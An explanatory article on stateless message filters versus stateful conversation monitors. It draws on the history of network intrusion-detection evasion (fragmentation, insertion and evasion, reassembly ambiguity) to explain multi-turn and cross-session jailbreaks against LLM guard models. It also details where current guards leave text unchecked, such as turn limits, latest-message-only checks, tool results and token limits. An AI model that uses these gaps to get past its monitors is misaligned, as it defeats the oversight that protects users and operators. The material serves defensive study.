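# Stateless message filters and harmful requests split across many conversation turns

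## Packets, conversations and the filters that inspect them

Companies that offer a language model to the public usually put an automatic check between the user and the model. A *message filter* is a check that evaluates each message on its own. It can stop a message that openly asks for something forbidden, but a user can also ask for the same thing in pieces, over many messages that each look harmless. Computer networks had the same problem in the 1990s, when attackers split hostile traffic so that no single packet contained the whole attack. Engineers responded with devices that keep track of earlier packets and join the pieces before checking them. A *conversation monitor* applies this idea to chatbots by evaluating a message in light of what came before it.

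### Packets, connections and signatures

A *packet* is a block of data with a header that includes the addresses of the sending and receiving machines. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) set out the rules for moving packets between networks and treats each packet as "an independent entity unrelated to any other". When a packet is too large for a network it has to cross, a machine at the boundary splits it into *fragments* and copies the addresses into each. Every fragment also has a flag that shows whether more fragments follow and an offset that gives the position of its data in the original packet, in units of 8 bytes. If a packet with 1,600 bytes of data is split into two equal fragments, the second has offset 100.

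The receiving machine gathers the fragments whose headers have the same identification number, source, destination and protocol, and puts their data back in order. This step is called *reassembly*. The four header fields together form a *grouping key*, a label that a machine uses to decide which pieces belong together.

Most applications need more than isolated packets. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* specifies the rules for a *connection*, which delivers an ordered stream of bytes from one program to another. The sender cuts the stream into segments, puts each in its own packet and numbers the bytes so that the receiver can restore their order and detect losses. Both ends keep a record of the addresses, the port numbers that identify the programs, and how far the numbering has reached. Machines that only forward the packets do not need this record.

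An *intrusion detection system* watches network traffic for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. An *intrusion prevention system* can do the same and can also try to stop the attack, for instance by ending the connection or removing the malicious part of the content. This distinction comes from the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide has no successor because NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it. For a monitor, detection and prevention differ mainly in timing. An alarm that comes a minute late may still help an administrator limit the damage, but a device that blocks traffic has to classify it before letting it through.

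The simplest way to detect an attack is to look for its *signature*, a pattern associated with a known threat, such as a string of bytes from a virus. The system compares the current packet or log entry with a list of signatures and reports any match. This works well against known attacks but badly against new ones. In Scarfone and Mell's example, an attacker evades the signature for a malicious e-mail attachment by slightly changing the file's name. They also note that this kind of signature matching keeps no record of earlier requests, so it misses an attack made of several events when no single event contains a clear sign of it. For example, a filter that checks packet fragments one at a time misses a pattern that begins in one fragment and ends in the next. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in commercial products in 1998.

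### Stateless and stateful inspection

*State* is the information a monitor keeps from one packet or message to the next. A stateless check keeps none, so it always gives the same result for the same input. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009) describes older firewalls as working this way. They compare each packet with a set of rules and cannot relate several requests in one session to each other. A stateful firewall also applies rules, but it keeps a table of open connections, with their addresses, ports and current condition, and blocks packets that do not fit.

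File transfer shows why this memory is useful. A user who connects to a file server has to log in before doing much else. Scarfone and Mell explain that most of the server's commands are suspicious before the user logs in but ordinary afterward. Because the command is identical in both cases, only a system that has recorded the login can tell them apart. They also note that tracking many simultaneous sessions takes a lot of computing resources.

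### Turns, context and guard models

In a conversation with a model, the basic unit is the *turn*, one message from the user together with the model's reply. Usage varies, and *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) counts every message from either side as a turn. The *context* is the text a model reads before it writes a reply, and in a conversation it includes the earlier turns.

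The model needs the earlier turns with every request because it carries nothing over from one reply to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer normally sends the full conversation history each time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes its requests as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the history on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go into the model, and OpenAI bills for them again at each step of a stored chain. The *context window* limits how much history the model can read. It is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a single request can hold, including the reply.

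The model therefore reads the whole conversation even when its filter reads one message. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of multi-turn attacks, put this in a formula. They write the reply at turn *t* as

rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁),

where V is the model, qₜ the user's new message and Hₜ₋₁ the record of all earlier messages and replies. A filter on incoming messages has only qₜ to go on. If the message consists of the words "And sesame?", the model can look up in H what the question is about, and the filter cannot.

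Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe two layers of defence that usually stand between a harmful request and a harmful answer. One is inside the model and comes from *refusal training*, in which developers train the model to imitate polite refusals to harmful prompts, mixed in with ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely after training on data that contained only about 5% refusals. That figure is for single prompts, and refusal training has weaknesses even there. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. They wanted refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, did not reduce general ability and could be corrected through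 small edits. No method achieved all three.

The other layer is an external monitor, often a *guard model*, which is a separate classifier that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and scores them for harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard that judges the user's prompt before the main model responds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of guard from one that also reads the response, because one model may comply with a malicious prompt that another refuses. Reading the response helps, but a guard that ignores earlier turns is still stateless.

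A guard model's name also doesn't tell readers whether it works as a message filter or as a conversation monitor. *TRACE* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that the paper says scored individual messages in its original release. The researchers gave the unmodified classifier the full conversation, with instructions to consider where the user's requests were heading, and ran it after every reply. They replaced flagged replies with a generic refusal, which makes the arrangement a prevention system in network terms.

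### Recall and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Suppose a monitor reads 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations, and flags 150 of the harmful ones and 100 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 75% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. Most monitors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold that the operator picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. A deployer can realistically halt or review only a small part of its harmless traffic, so Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%.

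Error rates also depend on whether a "case" is a message or a conversation. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would interrupt about 18% of harmless conversations with twenty user messages, if its errors were independent. Datasets also define "harmful" differently. Some apply the label to any conversation in which the user tried to obtain forbidden content, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* points out, and others only to those in which the model supplied it. Recall figures from the two kinds of dataset are therefore not directly comparable.

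### Three ways of spreading a request

A user can spread a request for a forbidden answer over a conversation by *gradual escalation*, starting innocently and moving step by step towards the answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how each step builds on the model's previous replies, so a late message may mean little to a reader who has not seen those replies. The forbidden content eventually appears in one of the model's replies.

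In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful task into requests that are each permissible, then combines the answers. If all the requests are made in one conversation, a monitor that reads the whole conversation at least has the information needed to judge the task correctly.

The user can instead split the pieces across several conversations or accounts. Li and colleagues call this an isolated cross-session attack because the sessions are independent and the answers are combined only outside them. They classify monitors by whether they observe the current turn, one full session or several linked sessions, and conclude that only a monitor that observes linked sessions can detect this kind of splitting. A network device can group packets using a key from the packet header, but conversations have no comparable key to mark them as parts of one task, especially when they come from different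 accounts.

Real attacks mix these methods, and Li and colleagues allow an attack to fall under several of their categories. For example, a user may well escalate gradually within each of several separate conversations. The distinction still matters because it determines how much information a monitor must store.

### The house sauce

Suppose a food shop runs an assistant on its website. The shop states on its menu that its house sauce has five ingredients, but does not name them. The assistant must not disclose the full recipe, which here means the complete list of ingredients. It may answer an allergy question about any one ingredient, since a customer's health can depend on the answer.

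The ingredients are mustard, celery, soy, sesame and anchovy. One customer asks about each in turn, in a single conversation, and the assistant truthfully confirms each one.

| Ingredient in the new question | What the message filter judges | What the conversation monitor has on record if the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mustard | One allergy question | Mustard (1 of 5) |
| Celery | One allergy question | Mustard, celery (2 of 5) |
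| Soy | One allergy question | Mustard, celery, soy (3 of 5) |
| Sesame | One allergy question | Mustard, celery, soy, sesame (4 of 5) |
| Anchovy | One allergy question | All five: the full recipe |

The message filter passes all five questions and applies its rule correctly each time, since the shop permits each one. Reading the replies as well would not help, because each reply confirms only one ingredient. A stricter threshold that blocked the anchovy question would also block it for customers who ask nothing else, so the shop would be refusing allergy information to people who need it.

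The conversation monitor can detect that an answer about anchovy would complete the list, but it is harder to say what it should do then, because the shop's two rules, which agreed for four questions, now conflict. A customer who is allergic to all five ingredients could have typed the same words as a competitor who wants the recipe, so the monitor can't tell them apart however much of the conversation it stores. Blocking the answer enforces the rule about the recipe but may turn away an honest customer with a serious allergy.

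If the competitor asks each of five questions in a separate chat, the monitor starts a new record every time. Each record contains only one of the five ingredients, and the full list exists only in the competitor's notes.

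## How split packets got past network intrusion detection

In the mid-1990s many routers used stateless packet filters, which checked addresses, port numbers and other header fields against a set of rules. *Security Considerations for IP Fragment Filtering* (Ziemba, Reed and Traina, 1995) points out that administrators wrote these rules as if every packet arrived whole. When a packet arrives in fragments, normally only the first fragment contains all the fields that the filter checks.

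The usual shortcut was to check only the first fragment and let later ones through. If the first fragment broke a rule, the router dropped it. The receiving machine then couldn't complete the packet and threw the rest away, so the router didn't need to store anything.

### Tiny fragments

Checking only the first fragment works only if that fragment contains everything the rules test. The Internet Protocol allows fragments with as little as 8 bytes of data, which is less than a TCP header. Those 8 bytes hold the port numbers and the sequence number, but not the flags, one of which marks a request to open a connection. If a site blocks connection requests from outside, a sender can limit the first fragment to 8 bytes of data, which puts the flags in the second. The filter finds no flags to test in the first fragment and doesn't check the second, so both get through, and the receiving machine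 rejoins them into the forbidden connection request.

Mogul had proposed in 1989 that filters keep some state about fragments. As Ziemba and colleagues describe the scheme, the filter stores its verdict on the first fragment under a grouping key and applies it to every later fragment with that key. They note that the filter has no verdict for a fragment that arrives before the first one, and that a router on one of several parallel paths never handles some of the fragments. The scheme would also do little against tiny fragments, because the filter stores only its verdict, not the data it was based on. If the first fragment contains no flags that the filter would reject, the filter stores a "pass" verdict and lets the later fragments through.

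Ziemba and colleagues recommended dropping every TCP fragment whose data starts 8 bytes into the original packet, which a filter can do without memory. If the first fragment holds only 8 bytes, the TCP flags must be in the fragment that starts there, and Ziemba and colleagues argued that no honest sender would produce such a fragment. Miller (2001), in *Protection Against a Tiny Fragment Attack*, found this rule insufficient on its own and added that a filter must also drop any first fragment with an incomplete header.

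Both rules rely on the pieces having an abnormal size. The questions in the food shop's chat have no such mark.

### Stateful firewalls

*System for securing inbound and outbound data packet flow in a computer network* (Shwed, 1997), a US patent owned by the company Check Point, describes an early design for a stateful firewall. Shwed filed the application in 1993, according to the blog post *The History of Stateful Inspection* (2016), and the patent was granted in 1997.

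Shwed objected that existing filters compared packets with a fixed-format table and couldn't handle protocols missing from it. The patented filter instead ran short programs that the system generated from the administrator's rules. It cleared its working memory before each new rule, so Shwed added separate tables where one rule could record a result for another to look up. The patent also covers a filter that stores results and uses them to accept or reject packets, which is the core of stateful inspection.

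Check Point dates its product FireWall-1 to 1994 and calls it the first commercial stateful firewall. The company explains that such a firewall decides about a connection when it inspects the first packet, then applies that decision to later packets while checking that they obey the protocol. This is similar to Mogul's scheme, but the decision covers a connection instead of a packet. For protocols without connections, a firewall can set up its own "virtual session". *Application Gateways and Stateful Inspection* warns that this gives "the illusion of security where no security exists".

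### Bro

A table of open connections doesn't show what the two ends are sending each other, so a monitor has to rebuild the stream of bytes to search the content. Paxson's *Bro* describes a monitor of the same name that did this at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The project is now called Zeek, and according to its published history, Paxson began the code in 1995. The laboratory ran Bro continuously from April 1996.

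Bro reads copies of the packets on the laboratory's link to the Internet. It rejoins any fragments, then finds or creates the record for the packet's connection, using the two addresses and two port numbers as the grouping key. Code for applications such as file transfer and remote login turns the data into events like a failed login. The site's own scripts specify which events raise an alarm.

Paxson ranks the ways of searching a connection for suspicious text by how easily an attacker can defeat them. Scanning each packet alone is the weakest, since even an accidental split can hide the text. A monitor can also keep recent text, such as the current line so far, but this fails as soon as a packet goes missing or arrives out of order. Full reassembly handles both problems. The monitor uses sequence numbers to put each new block of data in place, then searches everything from the start of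 the connection up to the first gap. An attacker may still be able to mislead the monitor, because some packets pass it without reaching the receiver.

### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

Paxson first presented Bro in January 1998. That same month, Ptacek and Newsham of Secure Networks, a security company, published tests of four popular network monitors in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998). The paper divides attacks on monitors into three classes.

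In an *insertion* attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiving machine rejects. If the monitor is searching for "phf" and accepts a stray "x" that the receiver rejects, its copy of the stream reads "phxf" and doesn't match, while the receiver gets "phf". In an *evasion* attack, the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts, so its copy is missing data and might read "pf".

Fixing one of these problems can worsen the other. A monitor with stricter checks accepts fewer packets that the receiver would reject, but it may also discard packets that the receiver keeps. To be safe from both attacks, it has to accept exactly the packets that the receiver accepts.

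*Denial of service* means disabling the monitor or using up its processor time, memory, disk space or network capacity. A monitor is easier to exhaust than the machines behind it because it has to follow the traffic of all of them. If a monitor automatically blocks attackers' addresses, an attacker can also forge an attack from an innocent address, and the monitor will cut off the innocent party.

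### The 27 tests

Ptacek and Newsham tested RealSecure from Internet Security Systems, NetRanger from WheelGroup, SessionWall-3 from AbirNet, and NFR from Network Flight Recorder. NFR was a general network monitoring engine on which users could build an intrusion detection system. The researchers treated each product as a black box, sending packets to a target machine and watching the product's console for an alarm.

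Every test imitated the same known attack, which exploited a script called phf on Unix web servers. The researchers chose it because all four products could detect it. Every test sent the string "GET /cgi-bin/phf?", but the tests differed in how the sender put it into packets. In nearly all of them, a program on the target printed the text it received, so the researchers could check how a real receiver had interpreted the packets.

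In 20 of the 27 tests, the target could rebuild the string, so the monitor should have raised an alarm. In the other seven it could not, so an alarm meant the monitor was wrong about what the target received. Two of the 20 were baselines to confirm that the product worked at all. One sent the whole string in a single TCP segment, and the other sent one character per segment, in order.

In the table, + means an alarm, − means no alarm, and ? means the researchers could not run the test. Where a row combines several tests, all of them gave the same results.

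| How the sender packaged the string | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, in one segment (baseline) | + | + | + | + | + |
| One character per segment, in order (baseline) | + | + | + | + | + |
| In IP fragments: in order, out of order or with duplicates (6 tests) | + | − | − | − | − |
| In IP fragments, one of which overwrites part of another | + | − | ? | − | − |
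| With sequence numbers that wrap round to zero | + | + | + | − | − |
| With duplicate or overlapping segments (3 tests) | + | + | + | + | + |
| Mixed with segments that have wrong sequence numbers | + | − | + | + | + |
| With one segment out of order | + | − | − | − | + |
| With all segments in random order | + | − | ? | − | − |
| Mixed with fresh connection requests | + | + | ? | − | − |
| After stray data sent before the connection opened | + | − | − | + | + |
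| On a connection reopened straight after a reset | + | − | ? | + | + |
| Inside the connection request itself | + | + | − | − | + |
| To a target cut off from the network | − | + | ? | + | ? |
| With a sudden jump in the sequence numbers | − | − | + | + | + |
| Without opening a connection | − | + | − | − | + |
| With a reset halfway through | − | + | ? | − | + |
| With bad IP checksums | − | + | − | − | + |
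| With bad TCP checksums | − | + | + | − | + |
| Without the acknowledgement flag | − | + | ? | − | + |

Seven of the gaps are in NetRanger's results. NetRanger came only with its own hardware, so the researchers had to test a customer's copy over the Internet. They had only one session with it and added many of the tests afterward.

Ptacek and Newsham warn against reading the columns as scores, since a single bug can make a product fail a whole group of tests. Some entries are also doubtful because the table conflicts with the paper's text. In the table, RealSecure detects the string despite duplicate segments, but according to the text it never did. The table and text also conflict over how SessionWall-3 and NFR handled overlapping segments, though they agree on fragments.

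### Incomplete state

No product detected the attack in any fragmentation test that the researchers ran on it, even the simplest, in which the fragments arrived in order and without duplicates. But all four products detected the string when it arrived one character at a time in ordered TCP segments. A stateless check could not have done that, because no packet contained more than one character of the string. The products must already have carried text over from one packet to the next.

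However, their state was incomplete. A sender can split data into TCP segments and then split those into IP fragments, and a monitor has to rejoin the fragments before it can follow the segments. A product that keeps state only for the segments can't follow them when they arrive in fragments. NFR came closer than the others. Ptacek and Newsham confirmed in a separate test that it could rejoin a fragmented packet, but it didn't use the rejoined data when it searched a TCP stream, so it couldn't match patterns in a stream that arrived in fragmented packets.

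Three of the four products also missed the string when a single TCP segment arrived out of order, and all three tested with segments in random order missed it. This fits Paxson's account of monitors that keep recent text without fully reassembling the stream. Segments can arrive out of order in ordinary traffic, for example when a route changes, so some of these failures could happen without an attacker. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that the vendors had not tested their products adequately.

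A monitor must also decide when to open and close its record of a connection. RealSecure ignored the message that resets a connection, so when the researchers reset one and immediately opened another with the same addresses and ports, it could not follow the new one. Relying on such messages is also risky, because an attacker may be able to fake the end of a connection that is still open. The alternative is to close a record after a period of silence, which every monitor must do in some form because it cannot store idle connections forever. An attacker can then wait between packets until the record expires. Ptacek and Newsham call this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which a burglar defeats an alarm system in a similar way. A patient user could get past a conversation monitor that discards older messages in much the same way.

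### What the monitor cannot know

Vendors could fix many of these faults. Ptacek and Newsham also make two general arguments that would apply even to a carefully written passive monitor, meaning one that only reads copies of the traffic.

They argue first that a monitor can't tell from the packets alone what the receiving machine does with them. A machine that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally accept. Each packet also carries a counter that every router lowers by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter runs out. If the monitor is ten steps from the sender and the target is eighteen, a packet with a counter of twelve reaches the monitor but not the target.

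Some mismatches are easy to fix. For example, a monitor that doesn't verify checksums can start doing so. But the paper lists nine ambiguities that a monitor can't resolve from the packet alone. Two depend on the layout of the network, one on the target's settings and six on its operating system. Storing more traffic would not help with these, because the missing information is about the receiver.

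A monitor could wait for the receiver's acknowledgements before treating data as delivered, but this helps only in part. An acknowledgement gives the point up to which the receiver has all the data. If the sender transmitted two versions of the same bytes, it does not show which one the receiver kept.

Ptacek and Newsham suggest that a monitor could at least report abnormal packets, even when it cannot determine what they contain. They add that such a report is of limited value to an administrator, who learns that an attack is under way but not which one. Paxson's experience at Berkeley suggests that these reports are even less useful, because harmless traffic there included very small first fragments, acknowledgments of data nobody had sent, and retransmissions that differed from the original data. On a typical day Bro's list of anomalies had several thousand entries, even after its scripts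 removed duplicates. Bro also sent about 40 real-time notifications a day, most of which were also innocuous.

### Failing open and failing closed

The other general argument is about what happens when a monitor stops working. When a security device breaks down, it *fails open* if traffic continues without protection and *fails closed* if traffic stops. Ptacek and Newsham note that good firewalls fail closed. A passive monitor can't, because it doesn't control the traffic, so an attacker who crashes it can then attack the network as if the monitor weren't there.

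Paxson built a partial remedy into Bro. A timer shuts the monitor down if it gets stuck on a packet, and whenever Bro exits unexpectedly, a script logs the failure and starts a simpler program that records the same traffic to disk. An intruder who crashes Bro can avoid an immediate alarm but still leaves a record. A site can close the short gap before the recorder starts by keeping a second machine recording all the time. Overload is harder to handle, because Bro could stop reading some kinds of traffic when it falls behind, but an attacker who knew which kinds would use those.

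Failing closed has its own drawback, since the service goes down whenever the device does, and an attacker may cause that on purpose. Chatbot operators face the same choice if a guard model has to approve each reply before the user sees it, as in the Llama Guard experiment in *TRACE*. They can decide whether the assistant should answer unchecked or stay silent when the guard is down. A monitor that reviews conversations afterward can only fail open, because the user has already seen the replies.

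### What reassembly solved

Reassembly works well against text split across the fragments or segments of one connection, because the attacker needs the receiver to rejoin the pieces. The attacker therefore has to label each piece with the right key and position, and the monitor can read the same labels. In a decomposition attack, the user joins the answers privately, so the pieces need no labels.

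Detecting an attack in a rebuilt stream still requires interpreting the stream and knowing what to look for. Bro's hardest case was remote login, where users type free text. File-transfer commands have a fixed form that identifies the user's name, but in a login session Bro had to guess from the surrounding prompts which line was the name. In Paxson's experience, the most effective part of the login analysis was nevertheless searching the lines for strings associated with known break-ins. Bro stopped analyzing the content if the two ends agreed to encrypt the session.

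Detecting activity spread over many connections requires another kind of record. To detect an intruder probing the network, Bro counts how many different machines each outside address has tried to contact, and it sends a notification when the count passes certain thresholds. The count doesn't depend on the order or speed of the attempts, so Bro can catch some slow scans. But the count also rises when a user visits many websites, so Paxson had to exempt some services. The tables that record these contacts can also grow very large. Deleting old entries would save memory, but Bro would then miss an intruder who probes slowly enough.

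The laboratory also restarted Bro periodically, partly to free memory. Each restart erased all of Bro's state, including any record of suspicious connections it had been monitoring closely.

If a site has several Internet links, a monitor on one link may receive only half of a conversation, so the monitors on all the links must share records to follow it. Even a monitor that receives every packet can rebuild the wrong stream, because operating systems in 1998 did not all join overlapping pieces the same way.

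## When monitor and receiver join the pieces differently

*Reassembly ambiguity* arises when two overlapping pieces of a transmission contain different data for the same position. The monitor and the receiver can then piece together different versions of the transmission.

The most common overlap is an ordinary retransmission, which repeats the same data at the same positions. Pieces can also overlap only in part, and the data at the shared positions need not match. *Overlapping data in network protocols* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the specifications for TCP and IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that Postel described, neither forbid overlaps nor prescribe which data to keep. Operating system developers therefore chose their own rules.

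### One string, two readings

Aubard and colleagues illustrate the problem with the word "ATTACK". One piece supplies "ATTA" for positions 1 to 4, and a later piece supplies "00CK" for positions 3 to 6, so both contain data for positions 3 and 4.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older piece | A | T | T | A | | |
| Newer piece | | | 0 | 0 | C | K |
| Result under a rule that keeps older data | A | T | T | A | C | K |
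| Result under a rule that keeps newer data | A | T | 0 | 0 | C | K |

If the receiver keeps older data and the monitor keeps newer data, the receiving program gets "ATTACK" while the monitor searches "AT00CK" and finds no match. If the rules are reversed, the monitor raises an alarm about a word that the program never received. In both cases, the monitor has both pieces and is missing only the receiver's rule for joining them.

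Ptacek and Newsham's definitions of evasion and insertion assume that a machine accepts or rejects a packet whole. Here a machine may keep part of a piece, so Aubard and colleagues compare the rebuilt texts instead. For them, an evasion puts malicious text in the receiver's copy but not in the monitor's, and an insertion does the opposite. Some machines discard overlapping pieces altogether and end up with no text. An insertion can waste analysts' time with false alarms or exploit a flaw in the monitor's own software.

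### Rewriting the traffic

Ptacek and Newsham had shown that a passive monitor can't determine how the receiver treats its packets. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, add that an attacker may be able to find out by probing the receiver. They therefore proposed a *normaliser*, which sits in the path of traffic entering a site, ahead of the monitor, and rewrites or drops packets so that the traffic can be interpreted in only one way.

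If a sender transmits the same part of a stream twice with different content, the normaliser can replace the second version with the first. In the example, it would change "00CK" to "TACK", so the monitor and receiver would both rebuild "ATTACK" whatever their rules. To do this, the normaliser has to remember data that the receiver has not yet acknowledged.

Handley and colleagues found more than 70 possible corrections of this kind. Correcting two conflicting copies does no damage, because the connection was already faulty. Other corrections alter legitimate traffic. For example, the normaliser can raise a packet's low router counter so that the packet does not expire on the way, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that relies on the counter. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site, but warn that people often underrate the long-term value of keeping a protocol's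 behavior intact.

More thorough normalisation also needs more memory and slows traffic down. Handley and colleagues note that a normaliser, unlike a passive monitor, controls the traffic, so it can fail closed when an attacker tries to fill its memory. It can also drop connections that make no progress and keep those that do, since an outsider can't easily fake many active connections without help from inside the site. But an attacker may still be able to make it cut off genuine users.

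A normaliser placed to clean incoming packets before they reach the monitor does nothing about ambiguous packets that the site's own machines send out. To guard against outgoing attacks, a site needs a second normaliser on the other side of the monitor, or a single device that does both jobs.

### Copying the receiver's rule

A monitor can instead join the pieces the same way as the machine it protects. Novak (2005) and Novak and Sturges (2007) worked out the rules used by the operating systems of the time. They found seven ways of joining overlapping IPv4 fragments and six ways of joining TCP segments, according to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the paper with the "ATTACK" example. Snort and Suricata, two widely used intrusion detection systems, include rules from this work, and an administrator can assign one to each machine's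 address.

Cisco's *Target-Based Defragmentation Policies* lists three criteria for choosing which of several overlapping fragments to keep: order of arrival, offset, and where each fragment begins and ends relative to those it overlaps. Every operating system uses all three, but different systems keep different fragments. A monitor with the right setting for a machine rebuilds the packet as that machine does.

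The monitor's settings need continual upkeep. An organisation may have hundreds of machines or more, their addresses can change, and several operating systems may share one address. The monitor's developers also have to keep testing operating systems, because an update can change the rule. Software that identifies operating systems from their traffic could automate part of the configuration. Still, in the follow-up, Aubard and colleagues assume that most real installations run with the default settings, because configuring them takes so much work.

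Zeek, formerly Bro, has no such settings. It applies one set of rules to all machines, and users can turn on an alert for overlapping pieces. Snort and Suricata can also raise an alert when overlapping data conflict. These alerts don't depend on the receiver's rule, but they don't show which data the receiver ended up with, so the monitor can't safely use the rebuilt data for anything else. Paxson found retransmissions with changed data in harmless traffic at Berkeley. Aubard and colleagues know of no systematic study of how often this happens, so the false-positive rate of these alerts is an open question.

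### Banning overlaps

A protocol can also forbid overlapping pieces. RFC 5722, an amendment to IPv6 (the newer version of the Internet Protocol), banned overlapping fragments, and the main IPv6 specification has included the ban since 2017. A receiver that finds any overlap should discard the whole set of fragments. If every receiver did so, a monitor could follow the same rule without knowing anything about the receiver it protects.

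Aubard and colleagues report that Di Paolo and colleagues tested versions of Linux, Windows and BSD in 2023 and found that none complied with the ban. Aubard and colleagues also ran their own tests, sending one overlapping pair of pieces at a time. Two pieces can overlap in nine ways, depending on their positions and order of arrival. Windows, Linux and FreeBSD discarded the data in three of the nine cases and joined the pieces in the other six. Solaris discarded the data in only one case.

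TCP recovers lost data by sending it again, so segments regularly overlap in legitimate traffic. A receiver that rejected all overlapping segments would break ordinary connections.

### Tests of current monitors

Aubard and colleagues compared how Snort, Suricata and Zeek join pieces with how four groups of operating systems do: Windows, Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD with OpenBSD. They gave each piece a distinctive pattern and sent the pieces to a service that returns whatever data it receives, so the reply showed how the operating system had joined them. They also checked which patterns each monitor reported for the same pieces. Snort and Suricata used the setting meant for the operating system being tested.

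Nine kinds of overlap and four groups of operating systems give 36 comparisons for each protocol. In the table, a combination is one protocol on one group, which makes 12 in all.

| Monitor | IPv4 mismatches (of 36) | IPv6 mismatches (of 36) | TCP mismatches (of 36) | Combinations open to evasion (of 12) | Combinations open to insertion (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snort | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
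| Suricata | 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Zeek | 9 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

All three monitors were therefore still open to evasion 27 years after Ptacek and Newsham's tests, though to very different degrees. Copying the receiver's rule helps a lot, especially for TCP. Snort was open to evasion only with TCP on Solaris. Its mismatches on IP fragments came from reassembling data that the operating system discarded, which can cause a false alarm but can't hide an attack. Zeek fully matched the receiver only for TCP on Windows, where both always keep the oldest data. The table leaves out the optional overlap alerts, which might have warned an operator in some of these cases.

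The receivers' rules also change, so a monitor that once matched its receiver can stop matching even if the monitor stays the same. In the follow-up, Aubard and colleagues tested versions of six operating system families from the past ten years and found that five had changed at least one rule. The largest change was in Debian, a Linux system, whose versions 8 and 9 treated only 44% of the IPv4 test cases alike. Snort's default IPv4 rule imitates Linux, but it disagreed with the latest Debian in up to 66% of cases.

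The follow-up also tested three overlapping pieces. Snort and Suricata handle these by applying their rules for pairs, so the researchers wrote several algorithms to check whether pair rules predict the result for three pieces. The researchers could predict it for only 25 of the 61 protocol implementations they examined. They also found plain programming errors. For example, Suricata miscalculated the length of a rebuilt packet and left part of it blank, so it could not search that part. The developers have partly fixed this error.

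In the earlier paper, Aubard and colleagues recommend that all operating systems adopt the same rule, so that the ambiguity slowly disappears as users install new versions. Until then, monitors have to keep up with several rules.

### Same rules, different alarms

Even monitors that receive the same data and use the same signatures can disagree. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Intention to Practice*, gave Snort 3, Suricata and the older Snort 2 equivalent versions of 4,661 detection rules. They generated traffic from those rules, sent it to all three and compared the alarms. They recorded 10,873 problems, counting one whenever the alarms differed or a rule fired that the traffic was not meant to trigger.

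The figure of 10,873 includes duplicate and overlapping rules that produce too many alarms, as well as cases in which an attack would not work on a real receiver, so it isn't a count of ways past a monitor. But Liu and colleagues also found serious gaps. The three products interpret some keywords differently, so a rule that works on one platform can miss the same attack on another. Some rules never fire because they require more data than the products inspect by default.

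Some of these faults come from the people who write the rules and others from the software that applies them. Liu and colleagues suggest stricter checks before rules go into use, software fixes, and common standards for rules. An operator who runs the same written policy on two guard models faces a similar uncertainty, and standards help less because the policy is in ordinary language.

### What a guard model does not read

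A guard and a model can process different text even though chat messages don't have overlapping bytes. This usually happens because the guard receives less of the conversation than the model.

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check for attempts to get around a model's safety measures. By default, the check reads up to the last ten turns, but a developer can change the limit. If the food shop's assistant confirmed mustard twelve turns ago, the default check would not have that answer, but a model that receives the whole history would. The check returns the text it examined along with its verdict, so a developer can find out what was missing.

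Developers sometimes deliberately limit what the guard checks. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that the guardrail checks all the messages by default, but if a developer marks parts of the conversation, it checks only those parts. Some filters, such as a list of banned words, still check everything. AWS suggests using the marks to check only the latest message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that does this, which it says improves performance and reduces costs in long conversations. With this setting, the guard is again a message filter, while the model still receives the whole conversation.

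Text from other sources can also bypass the guard. A model may call tools, such as a program that searches a database, and read the results as part of its context. AWS notes that its guardrail does not evaluate those results when a developer attaches it in this way. The guardrail's log can include the number of characters checked and the total, and an example in the documentation shows 39 out of 72. An operator who monitors that figure can notice that some text went unchecked, even without knowing why.

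Size limits also produce gaps. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a small classifier that reads at most 512 tokens. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This covers all the text, but the meaning of a passage can depend on words in another segment. Paxson found the same weakness in scanning packets one at a time.

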